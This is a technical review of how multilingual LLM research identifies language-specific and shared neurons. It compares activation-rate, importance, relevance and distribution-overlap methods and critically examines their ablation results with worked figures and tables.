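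Zeroing the non-activated neurons probably does damage because neither BLOOMZ nor LLaMA-2 uses ReLU, so a neuron with a value below zero still adds to the residual stream. BLOOMZ uses GELU, whose output can't fall below about −0.17, but a great many neurons have negative outputs. On XNLI, the contribution scores of the non-activated neurons in the upper layers add up to about as much as those of the all-shared neurons. Zeroing may do further damage if it also covers earlier tokens, because a neuron that is off at the last token may have been on before it. Fewer than 0.8% of neurons were off at every token of a fact-probing prompt.

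Zero is also a questionable replacement value for this kind of model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that setting units to zero and setting them to an average value caused almost the same pattern of damage in Llama and Mistral, with correlations of at least 0.988. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero. BLOOMZ has the same kind of ungated GELU layer as GPT-2, so its results may depend more on the choice of zero than LLaMA-2's do.

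A different replacement could test the claim about shared content directly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes resample ablation, which gives a component the value it has on another input. One could give the all-shared neurons their values from an unrelated German example. If the model then answered the unrelated example, or guessed, these neurons would carry content. If its answers stayed correct, the model would need these neurons to function, but they would not carry the content of the example.

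### Would more sharing help?

Wang and colleagues also argue that having more all-shared neurons makes a model more accurate. BLOOMZ, the instruction-trained version of BLOOM, is better at these tasks and has more all-shared neurons on XNLI (about 30% against 20%, apparently in the layers where they are most common). But instruction training also changes many other things in a model.

In a more direct experiment in the June version, Wang and colleagues took each partial-shared neuron that was off in some language and raised its value there to just above zero, which made it all-shared by definition. Average XNLI accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.2%, while doing the same to the specific neurons left it at 46.7%. A value just above zero adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so this edit is nearly the same as deactivating the neuron in the languages where it was off. It changes the neuron's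 label much more than its contribution, and removing some noise might produce a gain of about half a point.

With two, four or six worked examples in the prompt, BLOOMZ answered knowledge-editing questions better, but the proportions of the four neuron types stayed almost the same.

Partial-shared neurons do matter for knowledge editing, at least in English. In the June version, removing them lowered English accuracy from 96.2% to 68.8%, while no other language lost more than 3.4 points. The random controls added in the revision don't help interpret this result, because they don't fit the revision's baseline. Russian accuracy in the revision is 30.6% with nothing removed and 0.8% after removing a random 5% of neurons. The Russian baseline in June was 0.67%, so the control results may come from the earlier runs.

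## Classifying by what a neuron's removal does

In the schemes so far, researchers label neurons by their activity and deactivate them afterwards as a check. Another approach assigns a neuron to a language if removing it makes the model worse at that language. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) argues for this approach because a neuron's activity can correlate with a language even when the model doesn't need the neuron.

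This can happen in several ways. A neuron's gate may be open on most French tokens while its second factor stays close to zero, so the neuron adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Later layers may not use what the neuron adds. Or other neurons may add much the same thing, so the model loses little without it.

The obvious test is to remove each neuron in turn and see what gets worse. With hundreds of thousands of neurons, this takes a great deal of compute, and it can miss neurons that the model needs as a group. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Qin and colleagues found four units whose joint removal raised perplexity from 18 to about 1.6 million. Removing any three of them raised it to at most 24.9, and removing any one raised it to at most 18.5, so testing them one at a time would make all four look dispensable. The two schemes below choose neurons with a score that takes less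 compute, then remove them as a group.

### An importance score with a cut-off

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, count a neuron as important for a sentence if removing it changes the model's output vector by at least a threshold σ:

‖output with the neuron − output without it‖ ≥ σ

The double bars denote the length of the difference. A neuron that passes the test on every sampled sentence in a language is "language-related" for that language. Unlike in the three-way scheme, the term here covers any neuron that matters for a language, even if it matters for only one language or for all of them. Chen and colleagues also count rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons, so their totals are not comparable with those in earlier sections.

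In practice, Chen and colleagues use a simpler, faster method from *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which looks only at the output of the neuron's own layer. Removing a feed-forward neuron takes away exactly its contribution, *a* × *u* × **v**. Its score on one token is therefore the size of *a* × *u* times the length of **v**, which is how much the neuron adds to the residual stream. This is more informative than checking whether the gate is above zero, because it includes the second factor and the output vector. But it leaves out the later layers, which determine whether the contribution matters. The score is therefore still a measure of activity, and testing whether the model needs the selected neurons requires removing them.

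The cut-off matters here as much as τ does in the three-way scheme, but Chen and colleagues do not give a value for σ. The test is also very strict, because a neuron must pass on every one of the 1,000 web sentences sampled per language. Suppose a neuron behaves the same way in six languages but falls below σ on one sentence in a thousand, at random. It has a 37% chance of passing in any given language and a 0.25% chance of passing in all six. There is a 93% chance that it passes in some languages but not others, and so appears to have a language preference.

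### Shared and exclusive neurons

The six languages are English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. A neuron that is language-related for all six is "language-shared". A language's "language-exclusive" neurons are its language-related neurons minus the shared ones. Chen and colleagues describe exclusive neurons as "activated only for one language", but their formula removes only the neurons shared by all six. A neuron that is language-related for only French and German therefore counts as exclusive to French and as exclusive to German.

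| Languages the neuron counts for | Three-way scheme | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One | language-specific | exclusive |
| Two to five | language-related | exclusive, once for each language |
| All six | language-agnostic | shared |

To isolate neurons that matter for only one language, one must exclude any that also matter for another. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, did this for individual weights in LLaMA-2, using six languages. Removing the weights left over for Russian raised perplexity from 12.1 to 41.4 in Russian and from 9.4 to 22.6 in Ukrainian, but by less than 10% in nine other languages. Ukrainian was not one of the six languages, so weights selected this way are exclusive to a language only relative to the others in the comparison.

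Chen and colleagues summarise each model with one number:

shared neuron ratio = (number of shared neurons) / (average number of exclusive neurons per language)

Because of the formula for exclusive neurons, this ratio can fall when sharing increases. Suppose six languages share 1,000 neurons, and each also has 1,000 exclusive neurons that matter for no other language. The ratio is 1. If 100 exclusive neurons from each language come to matter for five languages, the average exclusive count rises to 1,400 and the ratio falls to 0.71. If these 600 neurons then come to matter for all six languages, the ratio rises to 1.78.

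Chen and colleagues calculated the ratio for 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Usually less than 1% of a model's neurons were important for any language, with roughly 0.3% shared and 0.3% exclusive. The ratio rose from one generation to the next, for instance from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B. It rose with the models' scores on MGSM and on MMMLU, a set of exam questions translated into 14 languages. Within groups of similar models, the average correlation between the ratio and these scores was 0.92.

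That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Qwen group has only three models, and any two quantities that increase with every release will correlate strongly across three points. The choice of σ could also contribute. If σ was the same for every model, a model whose layers write larger vectors would have more neurons above the cut-off in all six languages, regardless of how it divides processing between languages. Still, the trend appears in several model families and is consistent with newer models using common neurons for more of their multilingual processing.

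### When shared neurons count as agnostic

Chen and colleagues do not call a neuron language-agnostic just because it is shared. They reserve that name for shared neurons that contribute much more than exclusive ones, and they test this by removal. Removing random neurons in equal numbers barely changed perplexity, while removing either the shared or the exclusive neurons damaged the models badly. For each language, they compare the damage per neuron:

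importance ratio = (rise in perplexity per shared neuron removed) / (rise in perplexity per exclusive neuron removed)

A model's language-agnostic score is the logarithm of 1 plus the average of this ratio over the six languages. If both groups matter equally, the ratio is 1 and the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. The first LLaMA and the Qwen1.5 models scored around 1. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the two groups having similar importance, although a score of 1 corresponds to an average ratio of about 1.7. In the Qwen2.5 models, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones.

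They infer that the shared neurons in newer models have taken on functions such as reasoning and generalisation, which they call abstract thought. They argue that because both groups passed the same test, the two should be equally important unless their functions differ. But groups that pass the same minimum can still differ on average. Neurons that exceed σ on every sentence in six languages will tend to write more than neurons that exceed it in only one, so we would expect them to matter more even if both groups had the same function. The same problem arose with the all-shared neurons of Wang and colleagues.

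This selection effect does not by itself explain why the gap has grown, but measuring damage in raw perplexity may explain part of it. Suppose a model starts at a perplexity of 10, and removing its exclusive neurons raises this to 1,000 while removing its shared ones raises it to 100,000. The second removal increases negative log-likelihood twice as much as the first (9.2 against 4.6), but it increases raw perplexity about 100 times as much. The score will therefore increase very quickly as models become easier to break.

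Chen and colleagues also trained only selected neurons, on 100,000 documents per language. They expected training exclusive neurons to work better in models with a high language-agnostic score, because the shared neurons in those models would have little left to learn. Training the exclusive neurons raised the average MGSM score of Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the high language-agnostic score, by 4.0 points. But it raised the scores of the two smaller Llama models by similar amounts, 3.6 and 4.2 points. Training the shared neurons raised those two models' scores by 5.7 and 3.1 points. With 250 problems per language, differences of a point or two could be noise. It is clearer that training either group helped more than training random neurons, which raised scores by at most one point.

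### CRANE's relevance score

Le and Li's method, CRANE, starts from the model's output instead of a single layer. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the model's score for a prediction backwards through the network. Each neuron receives a share according to its contribution, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. CRANE then combines each neuron's relevance over the tokens of a text, which gives the neuron one value per text and a distribution of values per language.

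Unlike Chen and colleagues' score, this method accounts for what later layers do with a neuron's output, but it doesn't measure whether the model depends on that neuron. Two neurons that do the same job would both receive relevance, even if the model could work with only one of them.

CRANE then looks at the shape of each distribution, using its kurtosis:

kurtosis = (average of (relevance − mean)⁴) / (standard deviation)⁴

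Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest. Le and Li normalise kurtosis within each layer and look for neurons that score above 1 for the target language and below 1 for the others. They expect a neuron needed for a language to have more concentrated relevance in that language.

Kurtosis favours neurons that are rarely relevant over neurons that are often relevant. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on half of all French texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. If its relevance is 1 on only one text in a hundred, its kurtosis is about 98. Kurtosis also ignores size, since multiplying every relevance value by a thousand leaves it unchanged. LAPE loses the same information when it normalises activation rates. Le and Li say that kurtosis only identifies candidates, and that the removal test has to establish whether a neuron is needed.

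### Scoring the damage

To measure how selective the damage is, Le and Li introduce LangSpec-F1, which combines two fractions:

precision = (drop in the target language) / (drop in the target language + largest drop in any other language)

recall = (drop in the target language) / (original score in the target language)

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Improvements count as drops of zero. A precision of 0.5 means that some other language suffered as much as the target.

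They tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, with a different multiple-choice benchmark for each language. LAPE and random selection served as comparisons, with equal numbers of neurons removed. The accuracies are in percent:

| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
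| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.00 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.00 |
| Random, English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.13 |
| Random, Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.06 |

Removing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowers performance by 14.9 points in Vietnamese and by 10.6 in English, the worse affected of the other two languages. Precision is the Vietnamese drop divided by the sum of these two drops, 14.9 / 25.5, or 0.58. Recall is 14.9 / 37.2, or 0.40, and the combined score is 0.47.

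Le and Li conclude that neurons are selective for languages but not exclusive to them, because they contribute disproportionately to one language but also take part in the computation for others. The claim that they are not exclusive is well supported. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy to about 25%, which is what guessing yields on the three benchmarks, since all have four answer options. It also reduced English's margin over guessing by half and Chinese's by two thirds.

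The evidence that the neurons are selective is weaker, and only the Vietnamese set clearly is. Removing CRANE's Chinese neurons hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese (3.8 points against 1.6), and the random set scored higher on LangSpec-F1. Removing the English neurons reduced the English and Vietnamese scores by 24% each, relative to their original values. Each language has its own benchmark, so differences between languages may also reflect the difficulty or topic of the questions.

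The results for written answers are mixed as well. A model graded the answers from 1 to 10, and removing CRANE's Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese grade from 2.4 to 1.5, a larger drop than in the English or Vietnamese grade. But the base model's answers were so poor that the grades had little room to fall. Le and Li then removed the same neurons from the chat version of the model, where the grades started between 6.8 and 8.0. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese grade by 2.1 points, but removing the English neurons lowered the Vietnamese grade by 3.8 points and the English grade by only 2.0.

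In all three languages in the table, removing the neurons LAPE identified did less damage to the target language than removing random ones. Tang and colleagues, however, found clear on-target damage with LAPE in the same 7B model. They measured perplexity, which depends on every word of a text, while a multiple-choice test depends on a single choice. Many of LAPE's neurons are in the last layers, where they may help to produce words in a language without affecting which option the model chooses. This cannot fully explain the difference, because removing LAPE's Vietnamese neurons from the chat model did not lower the grades of its written Vietnamese either. Together, the two results show that a set of neurons can be needed for one use of a language and not for another.

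### Large effects from an activity measure

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, found that removing neurons selected by activity did substantial targeted damage, which suggests that activity is not generally a poor guide to need. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each neuron, they averaged the absolute size of *a* × *u* over the tokens of each kind of text and converted the averages into shares. They first set aside the 0.1% of neurons with the highest activity overall, because removing these damages everything. Then they set to zero the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each kind of text.

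The damage below is the average rise in negative log-likelihood, minus the rise from removing equally many random neurons:

| Model | On the matching text | On the other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.006 |

A rise of 3.37 means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of 29. Removing the Chinese neurons from Mistral raised the figure for Chinese by 8.58, which means the probability fell by a factor of more than 5,000. The figure for English rose by only 0.013.

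Armstrong and colleagues criticise CRANE for covering only one model family and three languages, and for lacking a case where no specialised neurons should appear. They add one by repeating the procedure on four groups of school and university subjects, including biomedicine and the humanities. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had more than 60% of its activity in a single group, while 0.65% to 1.14% did so for a single language or code. Removing a subject's neurons did little damage specific to that subject, although a simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's activations with over 85% accuracy. A model can therefore represent a distinction without having separate neurons for it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that separate neurons develop only when the training texts use different tokens, as with Chinese and English. English texts about biology and physics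 mostly share the same tokens.

Three differences may explain why activity predicted need here, when LAPE's neurons failed in CRANE's tests. Armstrong and colleagues measured the full product, while LAPE only counts how often the gate is above zero. They also removed more neurons, 2% of the model for each language, which is about nine times what LAPE assigned to a typical language in LLaMA-2 70B. The number removed is probably not the main reason in Mistral, where removing just 0.5% of neurons for Chinese raised negative log-likelihood by 6.09. It matters more in Qwen, where removing the same percentage raised it by only 0.57. Finally, they measured the loss on running text, the kind of test on which LAPE had also done well.

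The clean separation between languages is partly due to the choice of texts. The test included no close relative of Spanish or Chinese, so a neuron used for both Spanish and French would look purely Spanish. The text types also differed, since the English came from Wikipedia and the Spanish and Chinese came from a translation collection. The four sets of neurons hardly overlap. The most similar pair has 0.29% of its combined neurons in common, while two random sets of that size would have about 1% in common. But the selection rule itself keeps the overlap low, as it does for the neurons of Kojima and colleagues.

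The arithmetic test gives a reason for caution about the labels, because neurons that are most active on one kind of text can be needed for another. On English word problems, removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did, and this was the largest effect in all three models. Removing Llama's Chinese neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points, although the problems contained no Chinese. With 150 problems, that 10-point drop is only about two standard errors, but the effect of the code neurons is too consistent to dismiss.

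Other deactivation tests also support activity-based selection. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* reported that, for most languages, removing the language-specific and language-related neurons made results in the target language much worse. *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2024) selected neurons whose activity for one language was more than two standard deviations above the average. Removing them raised perplexity in that language and left the others almost unchanged. CRANE's results therefore count only against one activity measure on certain tasks, and selecting neurons by importance or relevance scores also requires a cut-off.

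### Needed in every language

In removal tests, a neuron is "shared" if removing it worsens the model's performance in every language. This is a third meaning of the word, which can also describe a neuron that is often active in every language or one that is active on the same content in every language.

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such a common core among individual weights. They further trained six models from the LLaMA-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on novels in English, Chinese and French, separately for each language. They scored each weight's importance for a language by multiplying its absolute value by the sum of its absolute gradients, which indicate how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the weight. They then added each weight's scores for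 the three languages and defined the core as the 1% of weights with the highest totals in each part of each layer.

Setting the core to zero raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.79 million. The model's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so guessing at random would give a perplexity of only about that number. Removing weights that were especially important for one language did much less general damage.

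Cui and colleagues also used the models' internal vectors to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. Removing the core lowered the correlation between predicted and measured activity by 60% on average. Removing one language's weights weakened the predictions most for native speakers of that language.

A "core" weight may not matter in all three languages, because the rule selects weights by the sum of their importance scores. A weight that scores 10 for English and 0 for the other two languages ranks above one that scores 3 for all three. The brain predictions worsened in all three languages, but the perplexity figure comes from English text only.

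A larger problem is that a model can fail in every language simply because the removal broke it. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and propose removing different percentages of the core and comparing it with other sets of weights whose removal does equal damage to language modelling. Their random control doesn't rule out this explanation, since removing random weights leaves the model largely intact.

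The critical units that Qin and colleagues found are an example. They found the same units whether they used English, French, German, Chinese or Spanish text. Removing these units from three models of about 70 billion parameters reduced accuracy to zero on multilingual arithmetic, programming, factual questions and following instructions. Every language depends on these units because the models can't function without them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found an even smaller point of failure in LLaMA-2 13B. Resetting one weight in a normalisation step, which rescales the vectors between parts of the model, raised perplexity from 5.9 to 83,224. This doesn't show that the weight holds a concept common to all languages.

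Some of the damage comes from weights other than the few most extreme ones. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues protected the two most sensitive dimensions of the 13B model's vectors and removed the ten next most important ones, perplexity still rose to more than 500,000. Zhao and colleagues' selection rule did not exclude neurons that other languages also need, and removing 0.13% of neurons almost completely destroyed a model's ability to summarise text in the tested languages. But when they removed such neurons only from the early layers, reading comprehension stayed stable in English and fell by 14% in other languages, so some of the effects depend on the language.

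The most informative evidence about a common core comes from an attempt to repair one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed the most important 1% of weights from LLaMA-2 7B and then trained the model on Chinese text alone. In one run the removed weights could change again, and in the other they stayed at zero:

| Chinese training texts | Removed weights | Chinese perplexity | English perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
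| None | at zero | 255 million | 4.2 million |
| 2,000 | free to change | 6.05 | 14.4 |
| 2,000 | kept at zero | 674 | 158,000 |
| 200,000 | kept at zero | 6.25 | 5,302 |

When the weights were free to change, training on 2,000 Chinese texts restored the model's English almost completely. (Removing the least important 1% instead left English perplexity at 14.0.) The model could not have relearned English from Chinese text, so most of what it knew about English must have survived in the other 99% of its weights. The missing part was something both languages depend on, and training in either could presumably restore it.

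This is good evidence for a common mechanism, and in that limited sense the core is language-neutral. It does not show that the core contains shared meanings or does abstract reasoning, because the mechanism could simply keep the vectors at a scale that later layers can use. The replacement test suggested earlier for all-shared neurons could show whether Chen and colleagues' shared neurons do more than that, since it would keep the neurons' usual scale but change any content they carry.

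## Comparing whole activation distributions

Removal tests can show what a set of neurons does, but researchers still have to choose the set. LAPE and the three-way scheme choose it using activation rates, which measure only how often a neuron's gate is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) instead compares all the gate values a neuron takes in each language, and tests its selection directly against both older methods.

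### Two neurons that activation rates misplace

The table shows two more invented neurons, F and G, in a test of seven languages. It gives the share of tokens whose gate values fall in each of four ranges. F's values are distributed differently for French than for the other six languages, which look alike. The same is true of G for English.

| Neuron and language | Below −0.1 | −0.1 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Activation rate |
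|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, French | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| F, each other language | 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| G, English | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| G, each other language | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Neuron F's activation is usually above 0.5 on French and below 0.5 on the other six languages, but its activation rate is 0.95 in all seven. Its entropy is therefore the maximum, ln 7 or 1.95, and the three-way count classifies it as language-agnostic.

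G's rates differ, but its entropy is 1.85, or 95% of the maximum. Low entropy identifies neurons that are active for only a few languages, so it misses those that are inactive for only a few. G would be language-related by the count alone (N = 6), but its score is far too high for the three-way scheme to select it.

The researchers found real neurons like F and G in Llama-3.1-8B. They also found neurons whose values are negative in every language, though one language's values are clearly separate from the others. Such a neuron never reaches the activity threshold, so neither older method can select it.

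### From overlaps to groups of languages

The researchers ran Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese through the model. For every neuron they made a histogram of gate values in each language, with 400 narrow bins where the table above has four ranges. They then measured how much each pair of histograms overlaps:

overlap of languages *j* and *k* = ∫ min(*p*ⱼ(*v*), *p*ₖ(*v*)) d*v*

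Here *p*ₖ(*v*) is the density of the value *v* in language *k*. With histograms, the overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each bin. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common. For F, French and Spanish overlap by 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.35. For G, English and French overlap by 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.25.

Seven languages give 21 pairwise overlaps per neuron and 63 ways of splitting the languages into two groups. The method scores each split by the largest overlap between any two languages in opposite groups, and keeps the split with the lowest score. For F, the best split separates French from the other six languages, with a score of 0.35. Any other split separates at least two of those six, which overlap completely with one another.

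The paper selects a neuron if its best split scores below a cut-off, set at the lowest 1% of overlaps over all neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B the cut-off was 0.40, and 3,626 neurons passed, about 0.8% of the model's neurons. The paper labels each selected neuron with the smaller group of languages in its split, and calls it a single-language neuron if that group contains one language or a multi-language neuron if it contains two or three. F and G would both pass, as single-language neurons for French and English.

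These categories look like "language-specific" and "language-related", but they answer a different question. The three-way count asks for which languages a neuron is strongly active, while the overlap method asks which languages stand apart. Suppose a neuron is strongly active for five languages and nearly silent for English and Chinese. The count gives N = 5, and the overlap method labels it an English-Chinese neuron. With seven languages, the smaller group can never have more than three members, so no neuron can belong to four, five or six. (With eight languages, a split into four and four would have no smaller group at all.)

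Splitting a neuron's languages into two groups could also miss a third group. The researchers checked for this by splitting the larger group again, and only 50 of the 3,626 selected neurons had a second split below the cut-off.

The exact measure of overlap matters little. Three other measures that compare the shapes of distributions selected nearly the same single-language neurons. The Wasserstein distance, however, which also accounts for how far apart the values are, produced a much larger and less selective set because it favours neurons whose values vary a lot. The number of bins matters even less. Using 10 bins instead of 400 gave 3,116 single-language neurons instead of 2,972, mostly the same ones and with the same languages. A fairly coarse record of the values therefore recovers most of what the above-zero test loses.

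### Damage to one language

In the main comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons, the three-way scheme selected 1,814 language-specific neurons, and the overlap method selected 2,972 single-language neurons. The researchers then mean-patched each language's neurons.

On Wikipedia text, the overlap method's neurons did 4.9 times as much damage to the target language per neuron as LAPE's and 3.1 times as much as the three-way scheme's. On FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated sentences, the ratios were 5.4 and 3.2. Damage to other languages was close to zero.

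The table shows the number of neurons and, for both replacement values, the rise in negative log-likelihood on Wikipedia text in the target language. "Overlap" is the new method.

| Language | Neurons, LAPE | Neurons, overlap | Zeroed, LAPE | Zeroed, overlap | Mean-patched, LAPE | Mean-patched, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 188 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.332 | 0.009 |
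| French | 822 | 780 | 0.121 | 0.297 | 0.141 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.075 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 199 | 0.406 | 0.881 | 0.918 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 0.239 | 0.419 | 0.336 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 1.724 | 0.834 | 2.169 | 1.596 |
| Average | 655 | 425 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.20 |

The factor of 4.9 is an unweighted average over languages, so the 199 Vietnamese neurons count as much as the 915 Indonesian ones. Dividing the total damage by the total number of neurons gives a ratio of 3.3.

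Damage per neuron is also an awkward measure because the effects of patching different neurons are not independent. Mean-patching only the 989 neurons that both LAPE and the overlap method select raised negative log-likelihood in the target language by 0.27 on average. Patching the 1,983 that only the overlap method selects raised it by 0.30. Patching both sets together raised it by 1.20, more than twice the sum. Patching the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE selects, more than three quarters of its list, raised it by only 0.10.

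LAPE's seven sets add up to exactly 4,587, so each neuron went to only one language. This may put LAPE at a disadvantage, because Tang and colleagues' original rule would put a neuron shared by Chinese and Japanese in both languages' sets.

The researchers also compared the methods with equal numbers of neurons, this time including the multi-language ones. They measured selectivity, which is the average damage to target languages divided by the average damage to other languages. On Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap method's selectivity was 4 to 8 times LAPE's but only 1.1 to 1.9 times the three-way scheme's. On SmolLM3-3B, it was 2.6 to 3.5 times the three-way scheme's. So the three-way scheme's language-specific neurons are fairly selective, at least in Llama. Small changes in off-target damage can also change these ratios a lot, because that damage is the denominator and is often only a few thousandths.

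Mean-patching the neurons selected by the overlap method also caused the largest losses in task accuracy. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test with 900 questions per language, it lowered Llama's accuracy in the target language by 4.9 points, compared with 2.8 for LAPE and 1.2 for the three-way scheme. On MGSM, the losses were 9.4, 7.0 and 4.4 points, respectively. These results are more favorable to LAPE than those of Le and Li, who found that removing its neurons damaged the target language less than removing random ones.

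### When the replacement is zero

Zeroing LAPE's neurons does slightly more damage on average than zeroing the overlap method's, although LAPE selects more neurons. The overlap method's advantage per neuron, averaged over languages as before, falls from 4.9 times to about 2.4 times. LAPE does more damage for Chinese and Japanese under both replacements, because the overlap method puts many of these languages' neurons in a shared group. The paper gives no zeroing results for the three-way scheme.

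In Qwen3-4B, the overlap method has only a small advantage, even with mean-patching. Its sets do more on-target damage on average (1.85, against 1.61 for LAPE), but LAPE's sets do more in four of the seven languages. Most of the difference between the averages comes from English, Spanish and Vietnamese. In Aya-23-8B, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, the overlap method's sets do more on-target damage in every language, with an average of 1.57 against 0.28 for LAPE.

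In the table above, mean-patching the overlap method's Spanish neurons in Llama does far more damage than zeroing them (1.843 versus 0.165), although the paper says the two methods have fairly similar effects except in English. These neurons' average activation on the other languages is −0.01, so both methods should set a typical neuron to nearly the same value. The extra damage probably comes from a minority of neurons whose average on other languages is far from zero.

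Zeroing a neuron only removes its contribution, while mean-patching also replaces it with one that is normal for other languages. After mean-patching, a model may get worse at Spanish because it has lost something it needs for Spanish, or because it now receives a signal that the text is not Spanish. Either explanation implies that the neuron carries information about language, but only the first implies that the model's Spanish depends on what the neuron adds.

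The control described at the start, which shifts random neurons equally far, rules out the objection that any large shift would cause the same damage. Halving the shift made the damage from random neurons even smaller. But the comparison with LAPE is still unfair, because the overlap method selects neurons for their large separation, and mean-patching shifts them by that separation. A further control could shift LAPE's neurons as far as the overlap method's, relative to their normal spread.

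### Groups of languages

The two methods differ most in the proportion of neurons they classify as shared between languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap method finds 2,972 single-language neurons and 654 multi-language ones, so 18% of its selected neurons belong to more than one language, compared with 60% for the three-way scheme on the same seven languages.

The researchers mean-patched the four groups that were most common among their multi-language neurons, and compared them with the language-related neurons for the same groups:

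| Group | Language-related neurons | Multi-language neurons |
|---|---|---|
| French and Spanish | 467 | 129 |
| Chinese and Japanese | 407 | 232 |
| Indonesian and Vietnamese | 268 | 26 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese | 187 | 78 |
| Total | 1,329 | 465 |

The multi-language neurons did about seven times as much damage per neuron to the languages in their group as the language-related neurons did (6.9 times on Wikipedia and 7.1 on FLORES+). Most language-related neurons therefore seem to matter little. Many may have passed the threshold for two languages while behaving much the same on the others.

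In Llama, only patching the Chinese-Japanese group did substantial damage: changing its 232 neurons raised negative log-likelihood by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. Patching the French-Spanish and Indonesian-Vietnamese groups had marginal effects, and Llama has far more single-language neurons for each of these four languages. In SmolLM3-3B, patching the Indonesian-Vietnamese group did considerable damage. The researchers suggest that a model with little training in a language may depend heavily on a few neurons for it.

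This explains why Chinese looked weak in the earlier table. Of the 403 neurons that the overlap method assigns to Chinese, 376 are multi-language neurons. The same imbalance appears in SmolLM3 and Qwen3, the latter of which had much more Chinese in its training data.

Steering experiments led to the same conclusion. The researchers tried to make Llama switch from English to Chinese by setting the activations of English neurons to their average on other languages, and those of Chinese neurons to their average on Chinese. This never worked when they changed only single-language neurons, but 89% of the outputs were in Chinese when they also changed multi-language neurons.

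Languages grouped under one label are not always related, because the method only identifies which languages stand apart from the rest. In Qwen3-4B, the most common group that includes English is English and Chinese, which the researchers attribute to the model's specialisation in Chinese. The two languages are unrelated and use different scripts, so they may stand apart from the other five simply because of how much text in each language the model was trained on.

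### Where the English neurons were

Earlier explanations for the shortage of English neurons were that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own, or that English shares most of its neurons with other languages. The overlap method adds a third explanation, that many neurons distinguish English from other languages because their activations stay below zero on English text.

In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selects 61 English neurons and the three-way scheme selects 28. Patching either set has almost no effect. The overlap method selects 188, and patching them raises negative log-likelihood in English by 1.47. In the three models examined, between 63% and 72% of the English neurons have a negative average activation on English text. For every other language, the figure is at most 9%.

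These neurons resemble G. In Llama, the average value of an English neuron is 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. Setting it to zero barely changes its value on English text, which is why negative log-likelihood rises by only 0.011. Setting it to 0.69 gives it a value that is normal only for other languages.

These may not really be English neurons. The zeroing result suggests that English depends on their staying inactive rather than on what they add. One could equally describe them as neurons for the other six languages, which would match a count of N = 6. On this reading, the definition of a language-related neuron covers them quite well, but the selection by entropy excludes them. Measuring the loss in the other six languages when these neurons are set to zero would help decide between the two descriptions.

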